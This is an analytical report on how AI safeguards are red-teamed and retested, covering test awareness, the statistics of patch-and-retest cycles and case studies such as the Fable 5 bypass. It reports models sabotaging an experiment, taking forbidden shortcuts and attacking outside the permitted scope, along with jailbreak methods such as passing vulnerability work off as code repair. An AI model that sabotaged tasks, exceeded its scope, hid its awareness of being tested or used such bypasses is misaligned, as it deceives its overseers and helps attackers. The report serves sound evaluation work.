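A third test offers a forbidden shortcut during very hard hacking exercises. OpenAI created the test after a security incident involving its earlier models and the AI company Hugging Face. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it built no training environments to target this test, though it does penalise cheating in other tasks. Both models metagamed far more in this test than in simulated everyday work. Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the task was impossible by design, while Sol's also covered how the trap was built.

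### Replaying real work

OpenAI's best evidence against withholding comes from a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI takes past tasks that its own staff gave Codex, its coding agent, keeps the earlier conversation fixed, and has the new model produce the next turn with simulated tools. The model therefore sees real requests instead of a scenario that a tester wrote.

On 54,218 such tasks, a monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. If Astra had been holding back misbehaviour mainly in the runs where it mentioned a test, excluding those tasks should have reduced its advantage.

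The check can't remove runs in which Astra recognised the simulation but didn't mention it. The simulation was also imperfect. When a judging model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Still, although a halving on real tasks is a much more modest result than a fall to zero on a planted trap, it is better evidence about everyday behaviour.

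### What spoken awareness leaves out

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate of mentioning tests could mean that the model was less aware of being tested or that its awareness was less visible. The rate is harder to interpret for Astra, because OpenAI found it better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at solving problems without written reasoning. A developer that trained a model not to mention tests would lower the measured rate but learn less from its retests.

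Some researchers therefore measure awareness of testing in several ways. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open models and separates what a model represents internally, what its output states, what influences that output, and how these change during training. A retest that reports only how often the output mentioned a test covers only the second of these.

A model can also recognise a test but misjudge its purpose. In about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test measured. A model that tries to please the tester but guesses wrong may behave well or badly by accident.

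Recognising a test may also make no difference to a model's behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through a new scenario in which an AI agent objects to an experiment it has to carry out. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said the situation might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8. Awareness did not reliably prevent sabotage, but the samples are too small to show that it had no effect.

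Recognising a test can make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But the institute points to earlier incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside the permitted scope.

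## What the numbers from repeated cycles can show

Chance can make a patch look effective even if the model never recognises a test. The risk grows as a developer repeats the cycle, because each round picks out the attacks that happened to succeed and the patches that happened to pass. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

### Findings that fail without a patch

Suppose a red team sends 1,000 different prompts once each, and every prompt has a 5% chance of success. About 50 succeed and become findings. If the team replays those 50 on the same model, each again has a 5% chance, so only about two or three succeed. If the developer had installed a useless patch between the two tests, it could report that it had fixed about 95% of the findings.

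The drop is smaller if some prompts are much more reliable than others. If prompt *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of findings is the sum of the *p*ᵢ, and the expected number that succeed again is the sum of the *p*ᵢ². Suppose 40 prompts always work and the other 960 work 1% of the time. The team still gets about 50 findings, but about 40 of them succeed again when replayed on the unpatched model. The developer can't tell from a single pass through the prompts which situation it is in.

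The retest therefore needs to replay the findings on the unpatched model as well, with the same settings and grader. One attempt per finding is too few when success is rare. In the 5% example, a patch that halved each prompt's chance of success would lower the expected number of successes from 2.5 to 1.25, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. With 20 attempts per finding, the expected totals are 50 and 25, and the difference is about three times its standard error.

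Without this control, the 90% refusal rate in Meta's Llama 2 replay is hard to interpret. If the old prompts had worked only one time in ten on the previous version, an unpatched model would also have refused 90% of them.

Verdicts can change between runs even when testers turn off the model's random sampling. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), models always chose the most probable next word, but tiny differences in computation still changed the verdict on 1.0% to 4.3% of items between runs. Changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out over the whole test, but they would not in a replay of findings, because every item starts as a successful attack and can only change to a failure.

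Retraining a model adds another source of random variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 models with a billion parameters each and sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Some pairs of models came from the same pretraining run and had the same safety training, except for the order of the examples. When one model failed to refuse a prompt in at least 90% of its answers, its twin did the same only 75% of the time. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs. A developer could therefore retrain on the same data and find that a quarter of its most reliable jailbreaks no longer worked at least 90% of the time.

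However, those jailbreaks had barely weakened. Chang and colleagues also took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, choosing them with half of its answers and scoring them with the other half, so that the same lucky answers could not affect both the choice and the score. The twin's average success rate on these prompts was 99.4% of the first model's. Many of the lost jailbreaks had probably fallen only slightly below a success rate of nine in ten. A red team can likewise select its findings with one set of attempts and measure their success rate with another.

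A new pretraining run on the same data made more difference. The best template stayed the best in only 27% of pairs, although the average rate on the strongest prompts fell by only about 7%. When a developer replaces a model instead of patching it, the best attack on the old model may therefore lose its lead for reasons unrelated to safety training. The effect may be larger or smaller in frontier models, which are far bigger. To separate the effect of the findings from that of retraining, a developer would need a second control, a model retrained in the same way without the findings.

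### Patching until the system passes

Now suppose that the red team writes new attacks for every retest, and that the system passes if none of 50 attacks succeeds. The true success rate is 3%. If the attacks are independent, a patch that does nothing passes with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.97^50 ≈ 22%.

If the developer keeps trying useless patches, the chance that at least one of *m* patches passes the retest is 1 − (1 − 0.22)^*m*, or about 71% for five patches. In Mayo's terms, a single planned retest tests the claim that the success rate is below 3% with a severity of 0.78, but allowing up to five tries reduces the severity of a pass to 0.29.

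A developer can correct for this by deciding in advance how many rounds to allow and running more attacks in each. At this success rate, a single retest needs 99 attacks to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. To keep that chance below 5% across five rounds, each round needs about 151.

A report can also include the rounds that failed. Four failed rounds and a pass would typically contain about eight successes in 250 attacks, close to the true rate of 3%, while the last round alone would show none in 50. But pooling the rounds is fair only if the patches did little. If the fifth patch worked, the first four rounds tested a more vulnerable system than the one that passed.

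### Reusing the same attacks

A developer that retests with the same 50 attacks each time can pass by blocking only the attacks that succeeded before. At a 3% success rate, it should expect one or two successes in the first round. After blocking those, it can pass the second round even though new attacks would still succeed almost 3% of the time.

Statisticians study this problem under the name adaptive data analysis. Machine-learning researchers usually set aside a holdout set, data they don't train on, to check the finished model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the check loses its value when researchers use earlier holdout results to decide what to try next. The model gradually fits the holdout set too, even though it was never trained directly on that data.

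Dwork and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what researchers learn from each check against the holdout set. If a result on the training data agrees with the result on the holdout set, the researcher learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the holdout result with random noise added. Dwork and colleagues prove that researchers can then make very many checks without overfitting, as long as not too many of them show a disagreement.

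They also prove a simpler result that suits retests better. If earlier checks have revealed *k* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^*k* possible sequences of answers, so the chance that the next result is misleading is at most 2^*k* times what it would be on fresh data. A developer that stops at its first pass has received only failures until then, so there is only one possible sequence before each retest. By the same reasoning, the chance that any of *m* useless patches passes is at most *m* times the chance for one. With a secret set of 151 attacks, that limit is about 5% for five patches, even if every retest uses the same attacks. This holds only if the developer learns nothing from each retest except whether it passed.

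With human attackers, most of the assumptions behind these results fail:

- Thresholdout's guarantee requires independent samples from one distribution. Human attackers build on their last attempt and borrow from each other.
- The holdout set has to stay the same throughout. A frozen list of attacks does, but a returning red team has learned from the previous round.
- The developer may learn very little from each check. Red teams normally do the opposite, handing over complete transcripts because the developer needs them to make the patch.

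The yes-or-no result doesn't require independent samples, so a tester who keeps a set of attacks secret and reports only pass or fail gets some protection even if people wrote the attacks. But the protection covers only attacks drawn in the same way as that set.

### What a clean test rules out

The 3/*n* bound, which FAR.AI used to estimate the cost of jailbreaks it never found, comes from the same formula. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. So 50 failed attacks in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 6%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a tester using sampling alone would need about three billion clean runs to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs.

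In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the upper bound on harm rate to published safety tests. The benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that gives no harmful answers to them has a harm rate below 0.57% at 95% confidence. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would produce no harmful answers in a test.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
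|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Kaur argues that, for very rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

These figures are valid only if the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template has *m* prompts and the correlation between their results is ρ, a standard correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

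The tester also has to say what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that drew such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%, but readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

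Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many messages the attacker sends, because each message depends on the earlier ones. If five separate campaigns all fail, the exact form of the bound still allows a 45% chance that the next one succeeds. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too crude for such small numbers.)

A few campaigns can nonetheless be strong evidence if they reliably distinguish acceptable systems from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, all unsuccessful, to match this if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of success against an unsafe system and 0.05% against an acceptable one. Testers can estimate the 90% rate by running the campaign on a model known to have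 the weakness, and in a retest they can use the unpatched system. The 10% rate is harder to estimate because it requires a system already known to be acceptable.

Clean trials, however many there are, put no upper bound on the success rate of kinds of attack that the tester did not sample. For example, a bound calculated from AutoRed's generator would have been far too low for ReNeLLM's attacks.

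### Testing again after a fix

The bound covers a test without failures, but a patch-and-retest cycle usually includes failures. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) ask how much failure-free testing a system should need after engineers fix a fault. Their example was the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wanted to use simulated demands, representative of real ones, to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

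Littlewood and Wright start by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After *r* failures in *N* demands, the probability density of the failure rate *p* is proportional to *p*^*r*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − *r*). The software passes when there is a 99% probability that *p* is below 0.001. If there are no failures, this takes 4,602 demands.

If the software fails during the test, one option is to fix the fault, treat the repaired program as new and require another 4,602 failure-free demands. Littlewood and Wright point out that a program retested this way would eventually pass even if nobody fixed anything. Their rule counts the failure against the repaired program and requires 6,635 demands in total after one failure, so the next test is longer than 4,602 demands if the failure came early and shorter if it came late.

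They prefer a stricter rule, based on the chance that the software will handle a stated number of future demands without failing. After *n* demands without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next *m* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 4,602 such demands, the software has an 82% chance of handling another 1,000 without failing. If it fails once, restoring that 82% chance takes 9,681 demands in total.

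| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands for 99% confidence in the rate | Further clean demands for an 82% chance of surviving the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,680 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,681 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 5,079 |

Under the prediction-based rule, the next test is always longer than the one the software failed. Littlewood and Wright consider this a virtue, because a failure is evidence against the system whenever it occurs. Under either of their rules, a bad system may never finish testing.

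A red team could apply the confidence rule to a more modest target. To show with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 1%, it needs 299 independent attacks without a success, or 473 in total if one succeeds. If the first success comes on attack 100, the patched system has to withstand another 373 attacks rather than 299.

The rules give the developer no credit for the fix. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that one fault may account for very little of the failure rate, and that nobody knows how much. For an AI system, this may be too harsh on a patch that blocks a whole family of attacks. The rules also don't account for fixes that make the software worse, a weakness Littlewood and Wright acknowledge. Retraining a language model carries more of this risk than an ordinary software fix.

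The harder problem is the assumption that test demands resemble real ones, because attackers, unlike reactor emergencies, adapt to the latest repair.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Testers can also use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 30 findings are 30% of the total, so there are 100:

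*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 40 × 30/12 = 100.

Between them, the teams found 58 different flaws, which leaves 42 unfound. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small samples, is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1. It gives about 97 flaws in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 129.

If the teams share a style of attack, they will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose this raises the overlap to 24. The estimated total then falls to 50, and since the teams have found 46 different flaws, only four seem to remain. Chapman's formula gives about the same total, with an interval of only about 5 either way. The estimate looks more precise even though the shared style has made it less accurate.

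The estimate can be too low even when the teams are independent. Suppose there are 30 easy flaws, which each team finds with probability 0.8, and 70 hard ones, which each team finds with probability 0.1. Each team finds about 31 flaws, about 20 of which the other team also finds, and the formula gives an estimate of about 48 flaws instead of the actual 100. Almost all the shared flaws are easy ones, so the overlap is little help in estimating the number of hard ones.

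Both teams must test the same unpatched version. If the developer fixes the first team's 40 findings before the second team starts, the second team can't rediscover the 12 that both would have found. It finds 18 flaws, none of which overlap, so the simple formula requires division by zero. Chapman's formula gives 778. If the patch removes only nine of the 12, the simple formula gives 280. The patch may also introduce new flaws, which only the second team could find. A developer that wants to know how many flaws remain after patching needs two teams to test the patched version.

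The estimate also depends on the testers being independent. If the second team reads the first team's report and avoids its attacks, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts that software engineers have used the method on program inspections since Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's list of defects as one capture. False entries in the second list inflate the estimate. If six of the second team's 30 findings were grading errors and all 12 shared findings were real, the estimate should have been 80 instead of 100.

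The teams also need to agree on when two findings are the same flaw. If they group findings too broadly, they count different flaws as shared and the estimate falls.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log, in tests where the true number was known. With real data losses and exact identifiers in the logs, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. The method did much worse in simulations that broke its assumptions. In one environment, matching records by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier, cut coverage (the share of intervals that contained the true number) from 94.6% to 40.1%. Another simulation made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that the remaining record could not show. Coverage fell to 18.7%, but the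 intervals were barely wider, so an analyst who saw only the estimates would not have noticed the problem.

Even a sound estimate covers only the flaws that such teams could find. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) states this limit for its own use of capture-recapture, which estimates what one sampling process has yet to draw, not what any process could find. For example, if two teams work only in English, the estimate from their results excludes flaws that appear only in other languages.

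### Separate teams make similar mistakes

The best-known evidence that separate teams share blind spots comes from software engineering. Some engineers proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

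Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, almost ten times as many, and eight failed together on two cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault occurred at both universities.

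Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

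Their experiment covered one fairly small program, and they did not claim that the result would hold for others. Writing faulty code is also a different task from finding faults in a model. But the proposed explanation also applies to red teams, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for another. This is why the capture-recapture example with easy and hard flaws gave a wrong estimate.

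Shared blind spots also reduce the benefit of hiring a second team. If each team misses 10% of the flaws and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second team misses half of the flaws the first missed, together they miss 5%. Dozens of automated attackers built on one base model may also miss the same flaws.

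## Retests by outside testers, 2025–2026

In four public cases since early 2025, people outside the developer tested safeguards again after a patch, or tried to.

| System | Who found the flaws | What the developer changed | Who tested the new version | Who published the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Anthropic and bug-bounty participants | Redesigned the classifiers | Members of the public | Anthropic |
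| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Classifiers, product settings and account enforcement | The same institute, in repeated rounds | OpenAI, then the institute |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Several parts of the safeguards | The institute tried, but could not verify the final version | OpenAI and the institute |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Amazon researchers | Added an improved classifier | Anthropic and CAISI | Anthropic |

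### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In early 2025 Anthropic described a way to guard a model with classifiers on its inputs and outputs. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. A language model generates examples of both, and the developer trains the classifiers on them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a guarded Claude model answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten.

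Anthropic redesigned the system mainly because the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the new version let 4.4% of attacks through, compared with 86% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. Loosening a filter can let old attacks back in, so the redesign needed a retest as much as a patch against a known jailbreak would.

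For that retest, Anthropic opened the new version to the public in February 2025 and challenged people to get answers to eight questions. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four participants got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

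The two results can't show whether the original or the redesigned system was harder to break. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, 3,000 hours of testing will produce none about 44% of the time (e^(−3,000/3,700)). The questions, prizes and participants had also changed.

The challenge had a good deal of tester independence because anyone could enter, although bug-bounty participants could have returned and newcomers could have read Anthropic's paper. Participants wrote their own attacks, so it largely had case independence too. Its method independence is uncertain because nobody sorted the attacks by family in advance. Institutional independence was weak, since Anthropic set the questions, judged the answers, paid the winners and published the outcome. But Anthropic had little reason to invent the outcome, which was that outsiders had broken its system.

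According to the law firm Burges Salmon, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the testers found universal jailbreaks that disguised harmful text in ways tailored to the company's defences. They also built a system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic used these findings to improve its filters.

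### A continuing exchange over ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle of testing and retesting with the UK institute that began in May 2025. The institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week.

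The institute had far more access than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the monitoring models' written reasoning. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could probe the others separately.

The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by retraining some classifiers, correcting how it enforced its policies, and closing gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. Testing only the model or the classifiers would have missed those gaps, because the material never reached the classifier that should have caught it.

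The exchange included two kinds of retest. OpenAI improved its monitors using a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found, and measured the monitors' performance on the same set, which was a replay. The institute then ran an adaptive retest, looking for new ways to get past the monitors. OpenAI gives no success rates for either retest, so readers can't compare them.

According to OpenAI, the institute thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker and eventually ban the account. The inference is reasonable, but the institute did not test it directly, because OpenAI had disabled account bans for the testers. An attacker who spread the work over many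 accounts might also collect fewer flags on each.

After the first round, the institute lacked tester independence because its own findings had led to the patches, but it knew the safeguards in detail. Its new attacks had case independence, but OpenAI doesn't describe them closely enough to show whether they came from new families. The institute is a government body and relied on OpenAI for access, though not for funding. OpenAI published its account on 12 September 2025, and the institute (AISI) posted its own about its work with OpenAI and Anthropic the next day.

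In the same period, CAISI also worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent itself. It found two flaws that would have let an attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, and the whole chain succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but doesn't mention a retest by CAISI in its account.

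### GPT-5.5 and the version nobody could check

In April 2026 the same institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that the testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew out forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model used tools over several turns. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the same finding, based on the institute's own account.

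OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. The institute was supposed to check them, but the version it received had a configuration issue, and it could not verify whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI doesn't explain the issue.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without an outside check of whether the jailbreak still worked after the updates. They may have worked well, but even a plain replay would have helped rule out a useless patch, because the jailbreak had succeeded on every query before the updates.

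OpenAI had also hired or invited other expert red-teamers to attack the cyber safeguards, and it writes in the card's next paragraph that at launch "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns were blocked." That statement doesn't cover the institute's jailbreak, but a reader who saw only that sentence might think that no serious jailbreak known to OpenAI could have survived to launch.

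The two statements also rest on different kinds of retest. In the other campaigns, OpenAI confirmed that later configurations resisted jailbreak strategies the testers had already shown it. This replay had neither case nor method independence, and OpenAI reported the result. The institute's original test was adaptive and institutionally independent, except that the institute relied on OpenAI for access. But OpenAI had supplied the harmful queries, so the jailbreak was universal only across the company's list of what an attacker might want.

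### The institute's later tests of OpenAI models

For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI and the institute went through several rounds of attack and repair. The testers could see the exact wording of the policies, the monitor's written reasoning and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

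The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still be of little use if its strange format makes the model's answers worse. OpenAI checked for this with the best jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so stopping that attack depended on the safeguards.

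By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones, which implies that it expected the patches to be narrow. Its forecast deserves weight because it had already seen several rounds of repairs fail to prevent new universal jailbreaks.

Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 over roughly the same period, with similar access. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. OpenAI values its long relationship with them because returning testers learn its policies and don't start from scratch with each model. Because of that relationship, they lacked tester independence, as the institute did. Unlike the institute's forecast, OpenAI's statement doesn't indicate how much testers would find if they tried again.

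The results for GPT-6 Astra in September look better. OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to provide a gain over what the policies allow and leave the model still working well. However, OpenAI's own attackers, with access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, did find the new jailbreaks mentioned earlier. OpenAI says the private testers were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but doesn't mention whether they could read the monitor's reasoning, as the GPT-5.6 testers could. The drop from several findings to none may therefore be partly due to the testers' access or the criteria.

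SecureBio, another outside organisation, tested Astra's biology safeguards. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Like the institute's hacking challenges described earlier, these tests measured what the model does when nobody has requested an attack, so they are not retests of the safeguards that stop a malicious user.

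The Astra card also gives some details missing from OpenAI's announcement of the 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The published rate combines the two halves, so Astra must have refused at least 83% of the prompts from the held-out attacker, even if it refused all the others. This is much better evidence than a replay, although GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% is partly due to the attackers having targeted older models.

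### Claude Fable 5 and the Amazon report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block cybersecurity requests. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers.

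Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and internal teams together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Within three days of the release, the government learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

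Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the unpublished report at Anthropic's request. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems, but complied when they presented the work as ordinary code repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

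This may explain why thousands of hours of testing didn't find the bypass. The pre-launch testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, and a routine programming request doesn't look like one.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

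Several security experts agreed. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. More than 40 people had signed an open letter against the controls by that Sunday evening. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it". The number of signatures is weak evidence about the bypass itself because, according to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not yet read the report.

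The government took the bypass more seriously. According to CyberScoop, it reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. This contradicts Anthropic's description of a narrow bypass. Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model at all, according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

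Part of the disagreement concerns code that proves a vulnerability is real. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on Fable's ability to write such "proofs of concept", which defenders use to understand and fix flaws. Anthropic's later guide to the safeguards classes fixing simple or known vulnerabilities as benign, but exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. The Amazon researchers started with a request for such a fix and, in one case, ended up with something close to exploit development, so each side can cite part of the same exchange.

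Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little new help. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities. The same technique might have helped with harder vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. A tester would have to try it on those, with the original safeguards in place, to find out.

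Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks and is working on it with Amazon and other companies. The scale scores how much new capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated only "informational". Anthropic's reading of the Amazon report would probably lead to that rating, while the Fox Business version would lead to a far higher one. The two sides can use the scale to discuss severity in the same terms, but it can't resolve a dispute about what the testers found.

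### The new classifier and its retest

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour in the report, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%.

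The difference could matter against a persistent attacker. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past a 99% block at least once, and a 10% chance of getting past a 99.9% block. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts or variations it tested. It also ran the test itself, using the technique it had trained the classifier to stop. None of the four kinds of independence clearly held, though case independence may have if Anthropic used new wordings.

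Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The block rate is evidence against the first prediction, at least for this technique. The second has more support, because Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it does not say how many more.

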